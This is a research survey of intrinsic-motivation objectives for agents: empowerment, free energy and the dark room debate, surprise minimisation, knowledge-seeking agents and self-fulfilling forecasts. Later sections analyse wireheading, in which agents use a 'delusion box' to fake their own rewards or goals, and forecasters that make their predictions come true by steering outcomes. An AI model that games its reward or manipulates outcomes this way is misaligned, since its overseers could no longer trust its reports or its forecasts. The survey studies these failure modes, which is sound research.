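Suppose an agent that maximizes empowerment stands in front of seven doors, each of which locks behind it and leads to a closet with two places to stand. The agent can go through any door or stay put, so it has eight possible outcomes, or 3 bits of empowerment. Inside a closet it would have only 1 bit, so it never opens a door. More foresight strengthens its preference for staying put. If it looks two steps ahead, it can foresee 15 outcomes from where it stands, or 3.9 bits, while a closet still offers 1 bit.

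Salge and colleagues point to a variant called sustainable empowerment, which counts only the states from which the agent can return. An agent in front of the seven doors would then have a single state and 0 bits of empowerment, so it would now prefer a closet. The variant would correct the inflated count, but it would not get the non-climbing agent moving, because the nine surface positions would remain the most that agent could move among freely.

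Another approach is to reward what the agent does instead of what it could do. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* proposes maximising the variety of actions and states along the agent's future path, so the agent has to keep moving and cannot earn the reward by keeping options it never uses. But *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) notes that the measure includes the entropy of the resulting states, and noise also has entropy. A noisy television therefore becomes attractive again unless the formula gives states no weight.

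### Infinite control, notebooks and echoes

With continuous actions, empowerment can become infinite. If an agent can set a dial to any real number and read the number back exactly, it can store an unlimited amount of information in the decimal places. With bell-shaped noise of standard deviation N, and dial settings drawn from a bell curve of standard deviation σ, the information that gets through is

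½ log₂(1 + σ²/N²)

A dial whose settings have a thousand times the spread of its noise carries about 10 bits. Doubling the spread or halving the noise adds roughly one more bit, with no upper limit. An agent that controls its own range of action therefore gains by making ever larger movements.

Belikov suggests bounding the actions and adding noise to the actions or observations. Both are necessary, because noise alone does not prevent ever larger movements, and Salge and colleagues show that a noiseless dial running only from 0 to 1 still has infinite capacity.

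Bounds also change which states the agent prefers. For a pendulum with a weak motor, the upright position has high empowerment and the hanging position has little. When Salge and colleagues gave the motor more power, a new region of high empowerment appeared around the hanging position, and in some settings the pendulum stayed there. More power lets an agent use several directions at once instead of relying on the one in which its actions have most effect.

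Their formula for several independent channels, Σ ½ log₂(1 + gain × power), reproduces the reversal with invented numbers. If one state has a single channel of gain 10 and another has two channels of gain 4, a total power of 0.1 gives them 0.50 and 0.26 bits respectively, while a total power of 10 gives them 3.3 and 4.4 bits. The bound on power makes the objective finite, but whoever sets it may not realise that it also determines whether the pendulum balances or hangs still.

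Belikov shows that a form of the problem also arises with discrete actions, using the example of a robot that watches a dealer turn over cards and can write in a notebook. Under one version of the reward, the robot earns one bit for each card if it copies down whether the card is red or black, because its notes later reveal what it did. A stricter version subtracts what the cards already determined, so copying earns nothing and the best policy is to write random symbols. A hundred random letters would earn about 470 bits.

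Empowerment also gives no guidance to an agent that carries a record of everything it has done. Salge and colleagues note that if an agent's sensors record every action it has taken, each sequence of actions leads to a different reading, wherever the agent is. Its empowerment is therefore the same everywhere.

A partner can take the place of the notebook. In another of Belikov's examples, two agents take turns sending messages. If one picks messages at random and the other replies to each in a predictable way, for instance by echoing it, the sender controls what it hears next. With 1,024 possible messages, that is 10 bits per exchange, and the partner can earn as much in return. The messages do not have to mean anything. (Belikov also mentions objectives that reward an agent for increasing another's control, an idea that researchers have since tried on people.)

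### Looking further ahead

Some of empowerment's failures come from short horizons and can be fixed by lengthening them. A two-step horizon reveals the hidden bit in Belikov's two-action world. With a one-step horizon, an agent in the middle of a cell whose walls are one step away has the same empowerment as an agent in an open field, and their empowerment differs only over a longer horizon.

At very long horizons, the differences in empowerment between positions disappear again. In the maze of 100 squares, an agent that looks 100 steps ahead can reach every square from every other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits everywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after all-powerful beings who see no structure in the world and have to act through weaker ones.

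Camping weakens in the same way. If an agent can reach the switch and set it within its horizon, those settings already count among its options from across the room, so it gains little by standing closer. The agent then has little reason to stay near the toy, but it also has no reason to do anything else. Hoarding remains at any horizon, because the agent can never recover an option it has irreversibly given up. The right horizon therefore depends on the size of the world and how much of it is reversible, which a designer may not know in advance.

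### Energy budgets and rival agents

Belikov thinks camping probably can't be solved by changing the agent. He proposes changing the environment instead, by giving the agent a limited store of energy that each action depletes and food restores. As energy runs low, the agent's movements become weaker and noisier, which lowers its empowerment. Food earns no reward of its own, but to keep its control over the toy, the agent has to leave it from time to time and eat.

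In his design, the noise grows with −ln(energy/full energy), up to a cap. It is 0.69 at half energy and 2.3 at a tenth. At full energy it is zero, so empowerment stays finite only if the world has another source of noise.

An energy budget should interrupt camping, but the agent can still return to the same toy after every meal. If the food is next to the toy, the agent hardly has to leave. A hoarder may never need to seek food, since it does not have to touch the toy. That depends on how much energy the designer makes it use while idle.

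Belikov also proposes adding rival agents. Their unpredictable actions would disturb the toy and make it harder to control, they would compete for resources, and they would keep changing the world so that no camp stays good for long. Earlier work by Salge and colleagues lends this some support. They found that unpredictable agents act as noise and lower the empowerment of an agent that interacts with them.

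Belikov expects rivals to fail as a cure in two situations. If they behave in regular or submissive ways, the agent can predict them and keeps a high degree of control. Rivals may also divide up the territory, so that each has its own toy and leaves the others alone. Both seem likely when all the agents maximise empowerment, because each loses control by fighting over a toy and gains it when its neighbours are predictable. The agents that trade echoes are an extreme case, since each uses its rival as a toy.

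To test the proposals, Belikov plans a predator–prey world with a controllable toy, a noisy TV, a communication channel between predators, and prey that try to escape. He would measure how much time the agents spend on toys, how much of the world they cover, and how low their energy falls before they start to hunt. In comparison runs, he would switch off the effect of energy on movement and replace the prey with stationary food, since an agent might chase prey for reasons other than hunger. These experiments were still proposals when he described them in September 2026, and he said he would publish the code as he developed it.

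## The dark room dispute and agents that minimise surprise, 2010 to 2025

Curiosity and empowerment reward an agent for seeking something out. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, based his free energy principle on the opposite idea, that living things stay alive by avoiding surprise. An animal survives only while its temperature, blood sugar and many other quantities stay within narrow limits. A living animal of that kind is unlikely to be outside those limits, so being outside them is surprising in the sense of −log₂ p. Christopher Thornton, an informatics researcher at the University of Sussex, published a comment on the theory's puzzles in 2010, Friston replied, and the argument about dark rooms has continued since.

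### Free energy as a limit on surprise

An animal cannot easily calculate the surprise of feeling cold, because the probability of that feeling depends on everything that might cause it. It can work with free energy instead. Let o be an observation, s the hidden state of the world behind it, P the animal's model and Q its present belief about s. Free energy is the average, under Q, of log₂ Q(s) − log₂ P(o,s), which equals

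F = −log₂ P(o) + KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s|o)]

The first term is surprise, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the animal's belief from the belief that its model and the evidence support. A divergence is never negative, so free energy is never smaller than surprise. The animal can lower free energy through perception, by correcting its belief, or through action, by changing what it observes.

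Suppose an animal expects to feel cold a quarter of the time and warm the rest. Feeling cold then carries 2 bits of surprise, and the animal's free energy is above 2 bits while it is mistaken about the cause. Working out the cause lowers free energy only to 2 bits, whereas walking to a warm spot lowers it to 0.42 bits, the surprise of feeling warm.

Friston's scheme for choosing such actions is active inference. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) describes a preference as something that an agent believes it is likely to work towards, so the agent has no separate list of things it wants. Predictive processing, a related family of theories about the brain, describes layers of neurons that predict the activity of the layers below and pass only the errors upwards.

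### The puzzle and Friston's answer

If animals act only to avoid surprise, they should find a dark corner and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) discusses this puzzle as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton posed it as a dilemma. If an animal takes its probabilities from how often raw sensations occur, it does best to block out its senses or settle in the least stimulating place nearby. If it may interpret its sensations through any model, the dark room is no longer a problem, but the theory that animals minimise surprise becomes true by definition.

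Friston argued that a dark room is surprising to an animal that expects light and movement. The room's sensations have low entropy because they do not vary, but surprise also depends on the animal's model. If that model gives darkness a probability of 1/1,000, every dark moment carries about 10 bits of surprise, and the animal will leave. Darkness is comfortable only for creatures that evolved to live in it, such as cave-dwelling animals. Friston admitted that this is close to a tautology and said the tautology was deliberate. He compared it to natural selection, in which animals exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist.

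Thornton responded with four imaginary camera robots at a football match. All of them minimise surprise, and all see a blob of pink pixels. The first works out its probabilities from the way light falls on solid objects, finds pink fairly unlikely, and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. The second takes its probabilities from the image itself, so it is hardly surprised and does nothing. The third expects texture everywhere and moves away until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth understands football, recognises the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees. Knowing that an agent minimises surprise therefore tells us little about how it will behave unless we also know what probabilities it uses.

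Friston replied that evolution, or a designer, would keep the robot with the lowest average free energy in its environment. Clark objected that somebody first has to choose the robot's job and the period to average over, and that many different animals live well in the same wood. For Friston, the robot's only job was to keep free energy low over time.

But choosing models by their average surprise can bring back the dark room problem. A robot that expects darkness and sits in a cupboard at the stadium has an average surprise of zero, lower than any robot filming the match can achieve. Evolution would remove an animal that did this, because it would starve, but a robot that runs on mains electricity faces no similar selection unless its designer adds it.

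### A preferred room

In the four-room world, we can model an expectation as a fixed belief about which room the agent will be in. The agent's surprise at each step is then the surprise of being in its current room plus the surprise of what happens there. An agent with no favourite room gives each a probability of 1/4, while an agent with a favourite gives it 61/64 and each other room 1/64.

| Room | No favourite (bits per step) | Expects the TV room | Expects the puzzle room |
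|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| TV room | 6 | 4.07 | 10 |
| Switch room | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Puzzle room | 3 for eight steps, then 2 | 7 for eight steps, then 6 | 1.07 for eight steps, then 0.07 |

The agent goes to its favourite room, the one it expects to be in, but if it has no favourite, the dark room and the switch room still tie. An agent that expects to be in the puzzle room stays there even after the eighth fact, when there is nothing new to see.

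An agent that expects to be in the TV room may still choose the dark room, because the TV's noise adds 4 bits of surprise per step. The agent will go to the TV room only if it considers that room more than 16 times as likely as the dark room. If it gives the TV room a probability of 1/2 and each other room 1/6, its surprise is 5 bits in the TV room and 2.58 bits in the dark room, so it stays in the dark room.

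A designer who can freely choose an agent's expectations can nevertheless produce any behaviour that a reward on observations could. For any reward r(o) over a finite set of observations, the designer can make P(o) proportional to 2 to the power r(o). The surprise of an observation is then a constant minus its reward, so minimising surprise is the same as maximising reward. *Active inference* (2019) contrasts reinforcement learning, which seeks valuable states, with active inference, which seeks outcomes that match prior preferences. The difference can be small in practice, and *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* acknowledges that in computational models the preferences function much like a hand-written reward. Friston's answer therefore gets an artificial agent out of the dark room only after someone has specified what it should expect to observe instead.

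### Three problems under one name

Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, argued that critics had raised three separate problems. The "negative problem" is why a surprise minimiser does not avoid stimulation altogether, and Friston's appeal to the animal's model deals with it. The "positive problem" is why animals play, explore and seize unusual opportunities. The "triviality problem" is whether a theory that covers all adaptive behaviour has any empirical content.

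For the positive problem, Sims drew on examples by the neuroscientists Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw. If agents minimise surprise, a wolf that eats what its ancestors usually ate should ignore a sudden glut of deer, and someone who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be unfamiliar. Sims replied that deeper expectations can outweigh familiar ones. The lottery winner also expects to be fed and to have resources, and the ticket helps meet those expectations.

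This raises the question of where the deep expectations come from. Many of them differ between species that share an environment, so animals cannot learn them from the environment alone. If they were ordinary beliefs, a hungry animal would stop expecting to be fed. Sims considered letting other mechanisms, such as learning from reward, drive some actions. That would remove the dark room problem, but it would also give up the claim that one principle explains both perception and action.

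Sims preferred to place the expectations in the body and in evolution. Cyanobacteria, for example, have an internal daily clock that separates photosynthesis from a chemically incompatible process that runs at night. If photosynthesis happens when the clock is set to night, the resulting phosphate resets the clock. One can describe the clock as a prediction and the phosphate as an error signal, even though the bacteria have no nervous system. Sims accepted that a principle broad enough to cover bacteria and evolution may be an idealisation, like a frictionless plane, whose value lies in the narrower hypotheses it suggests.

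Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, used a simulated agent to question the traditional belief that agents need accurate models of the world, to which they mainly attributed the paradox. If a model's purpose is to guide action, it can usefully be wrong, for instance by predicting a full stomach when the stomach is empty. This view requires an explanation of which errors a model should contain.

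### Can predictions replace desires?

In *The Dark Room Problem*, the psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone (2020) pressed the charge of triviality. They argued that hunger alone does not drive a prediction machine out of the room, because hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. They quoted the philosopher Colin Klein's prediction about himself: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

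Sun and Firestone granted that Friston's answer allows the theory to recommend leaving a dark room, but they worried about how much else it allows. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will not linger in them, then they dance because they predict that they will not stay still, and give to charity because they predict good deeds. The critics compared this to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. When the linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves without any reward, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. In both cases, the critics said, the explanation is either false or compatible with any behaviour.

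They also asked why a prediction should lead to action at all. A thirsty person who predicts that she will drink can remove the error by finding water, but it may be easier to predict that she will stay thirsty instead. To lead to action, the first prediction would have to resist contrary evidence, yet people revise it when the water is unsafe, or when they are fasting or on hunger strike.

An expectation that the agent can revise does not last long in the four-room world. Suppose the agent bases its probabilities on a memory of 64 past steps, 61 in the TV room and one in each other room, and adds every new step to the count. If it starts in the dark room and spends three steps there, its count for that room rises to four. Another step in the dark then carries 4.07 bits of surprise, compared with 4.14 for the TV room. The agent therefore stays, and each further step makes the dark room less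 surprising.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled optimism*, answered that useful predictions are optimistic. An animal's body goes on predicting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine, and the persistent error makes the animal search for food. Such a prediction is maintained by its precision, the confidence that the brain assigns to it, which can change. A hunger striker temporarily assigns more precision to a political commitment than to signals from the stomach. A child who sees herself as a maths prodigy, and then does badly, may revise the prediction, turning it from a goal into an ordinary belief. Van de Cruys and colleagues also argued that explanations based on desires are open to the same charge of circularity, since saying that people give to charity because they want to be charitable also explains very little.

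In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone imagined a "Homeostatic Room", a dark room with a drip that supplies nutrients and a thermostat that keeps the temperature right. The room satisfies every bodily prediction, yet most people would still leave. The theory could add optimistic predictions about friends and hikes, but what counts as optimistic depends on what a person wants. An ascetic might hope for a day of solitary meditation where others hope for a feast, so the theory would still rely on desires while calling them predictions.

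Pessimistic predictions are a harder case for the theory. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may ask friends to stop her. If predictions drive action, hers should make her drink, and her friends, once they expect it too, should encourage her. Likewise, people who forecast a stock market crash do not usually try to cause one. Trained predictors whose forecasts affect events, however, can actually bring about what they predict. A defender could say that people's pessimistic predictions have too little precision to drive action. Precision would then separate what people want from what they merely expect, a distinction previously explained by desires.

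An unpublished letter by Klein (2020), *Predictive Processing*, objects to the theory on grounds of speed. When someone opens the front door and sees an elephant, the higher levels of the brain have to try one guess after another if they receive only a one-bit error signal. A signal rich enough to correct the prediction at once could describe the elephant without any prediction. Klein thought the trade-off favours predictive processing in some tasks, such as motor control, but that nobody can assume this for the whole brain.

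The two sides disagreed on what would count as a test of the theory. Van de Cruys and colleagues said that once someone specifies an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, all its behaviour must follow from minimising long-term prediction error. Sun and Firestone replied that their critics had not said which results should lower anyone's confidence in the theory. A programmer has to write down an artificial agent's initial expectations, and anyone can then run the program to see what the agent does.

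### Expected free energy

The other reply to Sun and Firestone relied on the long run. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious inferences*, argued that an agent that leaves the dark room meets more surprise at first but learns to avoid surprise later. They formalised this with expected free energy, which an agent calculates for each plan before choosing one:

G = E[−log₂ P(o)] − E[ KL(Q(s|o) ‖ Q(s)) ]

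Here P(o) expresses the agent's preferences, Q(s) is its belief about hidden states before the observation, and Q(s|o) is its belief afterwards. The first term is the surprise the agent expects relative to those preferences, and the second is the expected information gain. The agent prefers plans with a low G, so a plan is more attractive if the agent expects to gain information from it.

The agent's behaviour in the four rooms depends on its preferences, P. If P is flat, so that the agent prefers no observation to any other, it seeks only information. It solves the puzzle and then has no reason to avoid the dark room.

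Now let P be the agent's own forecast of what it will see in each room. The first term is ordinary expected surprise, which for ideal predictions equals information gain plus irreducible noise. Subtracting the information gain leaves only the noise, so the TV room scores 4 bits and the dark, switch and puzzle rooms score 0. This agent avoids static but does not prefer the puzzle room to the dark room. Expected free energy therefore produces curiosity only if the agent's preferences do not penalise the surprise of learning.

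Proponents have presented the information term as a consequence of minimising surprise. *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods* (2020) states that choosing the plan with the lowest expected free energy minimises the expected surprise of future observations. Seth and colleagues write that the information-seeking terms "arise naturally out of the mathematical formalism" and are not ad hoc additions.

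The algebra gives reason for doubt. Suppose the agent will update its beliefs correctly after each future observation. Its free energy will then equal its surprise, and averaging over possible observations gives

E[log₂ Q(s|o) − log₂ P(o,s)] = E[−log₂ P(o)]

There is no reward for information here. Expected free energy comes from putting the earlier belief, Q(s), in place of the updated one:

E[log₂ Q(s) − log₂ P(o,s)] = E[−log₂ P(o)] − expected information gain

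Expected free energy is a lower bound on expected surprise, whereas free energy is an upper bound on surprise, so an agent can lower its expected free energy by learning more without reducing the surprise it will actually meet. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* traces the information term to the same use of the earlier belief. It defends this choice by arguing that expected free energy serves as a prior belief about which plans the agent will follow. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, who all signed the letter with Seth, had argued in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, first released in April 2020, that exploration does not follow directly from minimising free energy into the future.

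The informal argument can still succeed without the extra term. If surprises keep arriving, an agent may benefit from accepting some now to learn how to prevent more later. How much it will accept depends on how far ahead it looks. Sun and Firestone complained that Seth and colleagues had not said whether people look ahead a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. They added that a terminally ill patient who takes a long-desired trip has little future surprise to reduce. Seth and colleagues conceded that the approach may not explain in detail why people ride roller coasters or read poetry.

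### Skill in unstable worlds

Glen Berseth and colleagues built *SMiRL*, an agent for environments that keep producing surprises. Its reward is the log probability of each new state under a running estimate of the state distribution, which restarts every episode. The reward has no term for information gain and no preferred state.

The agent also observes the estimate, so it can learn to plan for how its current states will change later rewards. For example, it may gain more reward overall by going through unfamiliar states to build a shelter, because the states inside will be alike from then on.

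In Tetris, blocks keep falling whatever the player does. Bad play fills the board in many different ways, while good play keeps returning it to a nearly empty state. The surprise minimiser learned to play almost perfectly, without losing, and matched an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. That penalty comes only at the end of a game, whereas surprise provides feedback on every move. Two novelty-seeking agents built increasingly varied piles of blocks, and their scores fell.

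In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, the surprise minimiser learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated human figure learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, to jump forward on a moving treadmill and to stay on a pedestal while objects flew at it. The novelty seekers jumped off the cliff and the pedestal, because there are many ways to fall.

The researchers predicted where this would work by comparing the entropy of the states visited by a surprise minimiser, a novelty seeker and an agent acting at random. In an unstable world, random behaviour already produces a lot of entropy, so an agent can lower it much more than raise it. A negative sum in the table indicates such a world.

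| Game | Novelty seeker minus random | Surprise minimiser minus random | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom: DefendTheLine | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom: TakeCover | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Assault (Atari) | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| Gravitar (Atari) | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

Berseth and colleagues chose their main test worlds because they were unstable, and expected the method to do poorly on most Atari games. Later results fit that expectation. Hugessen and colleagues, whose surprise minimiser stood still in the maze, also tested one on the Atari game Freeway, where it scored zero.

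The worlds where the agent succeeded also offered no trivial way to avoid surprise. If Tetris had included a pause button, the agent could have pressed it to keep the board perfectly predictable, and the reward would not have penalised this. One of the test worlds did contain something close to a dark room. In HauntedHouse, enemies chased the agent until it found doors, placed differently in each episode, that led to a room they could not enter. The trained agent searched for the doors, accepting more surprise early on in exchange for less once it reached the room. The designers wanted the agent to reach this room, so nobody would call its behaviour degenerate.

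The agent could not find that room by minimising surprise alone. It also needed a bonus for visiting rarely seen states, and a novelty bonus improved the treadmill figure's gait too. The two rewards conflict less than they seem to, because *SMiRL* measures familiarity within one episode, while the novelty methods measure it over all of training. An agent can therefore seek novelty across many episodes and use what it finds to make each episode less surprising.

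The experiments also show how easily designers can steer the agent by setting its expectations. When the researchers filled the running estimate with pictures of a Tetris board in a box or checkerboard pattern, the agent arranged its blocks to match. Starting the estimate with eight recordings of walking helped the human figure learn to walk with fewer falls. Designers also influence behaviour, less obviously, by choosing what the agent observes, since it can only be surprised by what it senses.

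### Switching between calm and surprise

If surprise minimisers fail in quiet worlds and surprise maximisers fail in noisy ones, an agent might do better with both objectives. Hugessen and colleagues describe two earlier attempts to combine them. Arnaud Fickinger and colleagues (2021) had a surprise-seeking player and a surprise-avoiding player compete by taking turns, which can make training unstable. Andrew Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained one agent with two sets of skills, one for raising surprise and one for lowering it. Both methods switched objectives after fixed periods, regardless of the environment.

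Hugessen and colleagues let the agent choose. Before each episode, a simple learning rule picks one of the two objectives, favouring the one that has worked better so far but still trying the other occasionally. It judges them by how far the agent's entropy ends up from that of an agent acting at random:

feedback = |H(agent) − H(random)| / H(random)

The idea is that a random agent has no control over its entropy, so a large difference from that entropy in either direction shows control. With this method, the agent chose to raise surprise in the maze and to lower it in Tetris, and did well in both. In the large butterfly field, it chose to lower surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies.

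A large change in entropy is not always a useful one, though. In a small field, where catching and avoiding butterflies changed the entropy by about the same amount, the agent settled on avoiding them. When butterflies were very dense, a random agent already caught many, so avoiding them changed the entropy more, and the agent again did badly at the task. In Freeway, one of the simplified Atari games, it matched an agent trained on the score. In Space Invaders, Seaquest and Asterix, an agent trained on the score had about the same entropy as a random one, so controlling entropy had little to do with playing well.

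The feedback can also lead the agent back to the dark room. When observations take a limited number of values, entropy cannot fall below zero, so the feedback for lowering it is at most 100 per cent, which an agent gets by seeing one unchanging thing. Raising entropy gives more feedback only if the agent more than doubles it. In the four-room world after the puzzle is finished, an agent that spends equal time in each room and sets the switch at random has an entropy of 4.25 bits. The maximum, with all 50 different views equally likely, is 5.64 bits, an increase of 33 per cent. The adaptive agent would therefore choose to minimise surprise, and could do so by sitting in the dark.

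### Entropy under constraints

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, from 2025, treats several drives as versions of one aim, keeping possibilities as varied as some constraint permits. Empowerment is one of these, with control as the constraint. If the television in the four-room world has 64 pictures, the entropy of observations is 6 bits in the TV room and 5 in the switch room, so an agent maximising that entropy alone would choose the TV room. An agent maximising empowerment would still choose the switch room, because it controls none of the television's variety.

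Active inference adds the constraint that observations should fit the agent's model, including its preferences. In one version, the agent minimises the average expected free energy of its plans minus the entropy of its choice among them, so it gives similar probability to plans that are about equally good. If its preferences are flat and there is no ambiguity about hidden states, it nearly becomes an empowerment maximiser.

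The 2025 paper argues that the proposal to maximise the variety of future actions and states contains a hidden constraint. Agents built this way avoid death in simulations because the programmers model death as a state with no further actions, and therefore no entropy. In a physically realistic model, a dying body breaks down into its surroundings, and entropy rises. An agent that maximises entropy should then seek death, unless it already separates itself from its environment and counts only the variety that it can produce by staying alive.

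## Agents that make their own inputs predictable, 2011 to 2023

An agent rewarded for correct predictions can improve its score by learning more about its world or by making the world easier to predict. Self-predictability means scoring well by making one's own inputs or behaviour more regular. An agent doesn't need to search for a dark room if it can alter what reaches its sensors or make forecasts that come true because people act on them.

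### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes four hypothetical agents that can rewrite their own observations. All four are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. Such an agent considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives each a prior weight, which in the standard version is higher for shorter programs. It then plans the actions with the highest expected value. The four differ only in what they value.

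The delusion box sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box. The box runs the program on the world's output and passes the result to the agent. The initial program leaves that output unchanged.

A reward-seeking agent programs the box to show it the maximum reward, 1, at every step. It doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it starts using the box by the time it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r), which is 2/3 when r is 0.5.

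An agent that seeks a goal does much the same. Its goal is a condition on its observations, so it makes the box display the shortest sequence that meets the condition. In Ring and Orseau's design, a goal loses half its value with each step of delay. If faking the goal takes one step and achieving it takes five, the fake is worth 16 times as much, so the agent will try the box even if the probability that it exists is just over 1/16.

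An agent that seeks correct predictions uses a delusion box to replace its observations with something simple, such as an endless row of zeros. An ideal predictor makes roughly −log₂ w errors while learning a world with prior weight w, so it could make about 1,000 errors learning a complicated world with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. It makes fewer errors learning only that the world contains a delusion box, because many possible worlds contain one. After that, the agent can use the box to block out the world and make no more errors.

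Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a lasting reason not to use the box. It tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. Because it programs the box itself, it can already predict what the box will show, so seeing the output rules out no worlds. Using the box also hides the outside observations that could rule some out.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code, so that the agent could in effect die. The reward seeker can fake its reward and still watch for threats, because it only has to replace the reward signal. Ring and Orseau argued that, under some simplifying conditions, the reward seeker would behave exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to survive. The prediction seeker faces a dilemma, because to watch for threats it must take in observations that it may fail to predict.

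These are informal arguments about agents that nobody can build, and Ring and Orseau called them "statements" instead of theorems. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes a different remedy, defining what the agent values in terms of its model of the world instead of its raw observations. If its model is accurate, an agent that wants a door to be open would then gain nothing from a picture of an open door. This helps an agent with a goal in the world but not a prediction seeker, which values the match between its predictions and its observations, because the delusion box does improve that match.

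### Knowledge that excludes noise

Orseau explained the knowledge seeker's advantage in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). An agent can fake a reward, but it can't fake new knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put into its environment. He thought, without being sure, that knowledge might be the only nontrivial objective an agent can't fake.

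The argument assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power. A real agent could program the box to show the digits of a number the agent hasn't yet calculated. It would then be surprised by its own program's output, and a crude measure of knowledge might reward it for watching.

The first knowledge-seeking agents also had a problem with noise. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau proved that, for suitable planning horizons, his agent comes to explore as well as the best possible policy. But the proof covered only deterministic worlds, and Orseau said in the interview that in other worlds the agent might stare at a detuned television forever.

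In the TV room of the four-room world, an agent that considers only deterministic worlds has to treat the random pictures as a fixed sequence. Each picture rules out about 15/16 of the sequences that were still possible, so the agent counts 4 bits of new knowledge at every step. These gains never end, because there is always another picture and the agent never considers that the pictures might be random.

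Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, allowed possible worlds to be random and changed the definition of knowledge. Their agent, KL-KSA, maximises expected information gain, so once it has learned that the television is random, it gains no information from a new picture. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls this kind of agent information-seeking and the earlier kind entropy-seeking. The two objectives differ only in noisy worlds.

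Orseau and colleagues proved that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of its actions, including actions it does not take. They also showed that it does not treat noise as information and that it avoids inescapable traps. A trap that shows the same thing whatever the agent does would be ideal for a prediction-seeking agent, but a knowledge-seeking agent would have nothing to learn there.

The guarantee holds only if the agent starts with a list of possible worlds that includes the true one, with some prior weight on each. The list may be infinite, as long as the worlds can be numbered. In the main case, it contains every world that a computer program could simulate, including random ones, with weights based on program length. No computer can carry out the calculation over this list exactly. A practical agent has to use a shorter list, and if none of its worlds contains a random television,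 the agent may again treat static as something it can learn from.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, compared approximations of such agents in a small grid world with a source of random observations next to the starting square. Two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the noise, while the information-seeking agent explored normally. The result supports the change of definition, though the grid world is far easier to model than the worlds in the proof.

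### Self-fulfilling forecasts

A forecaster can make its own forecasts correct without a delusion box if people act on them. Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the paper announces 5 per cent, few readers withdraw and the probability is 5 per cent. If it announces 95 per cent, many withdraw and the probability is 95 per cent. A forecast of 50 per cent would also be correct.

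Each forecast is honest once it is public, but they do not score equally well. The expected surprise of an honest forecast is the entropy of the outcome, which is highest at 50 per cent:

| Announced probability of a run | Actual probability | Expected surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.29 |

A forecaster that minimises surprise therefore avoids 50 per cent. It is indifferent between the other two because its score doesn't measure whether the bank survives.

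The same happens under other standard scoring rules. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who cannot influence the outcome always does best, on average, by reporting its true beliefs. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast a fixed point if the forecaster still believes it after announcing it. They prove that, under any strictly proper rule, a fixed point that is an average of other fixed points scores worse than at least one of them. The 50 per cent forecast is the average of the 5 and 95 per cent forecasts, so no such rule can make it the best choice.

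If the forecaster can announce any number, the best one is usually not even honest. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which an announced probability p of a bank run makes the actual probability

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The honest forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent each have an expected surprise of 0.47 bits. Announcing about 97 per cent raises the actual probability to about 94 per cent and lowers the expected surprise to 0.36 bits, because the bank becomes predictable enough to outweigh the forecast's small error.

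Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this is typical. For a function f drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, a best forecast that lies strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point. They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes in 948 randomly generated worlds, using a standard score based on squared errors. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the true probabilities, on a scale where forecasts that are certain of two different outcomes are 1.41 apart.

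Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. If there are two outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit, a rule can keep the best forecast as close to honest as desired. But the penalty for a given error must then vary enormously across probabilities, and the rule still favours an extreme fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that with three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

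### Predict-O-Matic and performative prediction

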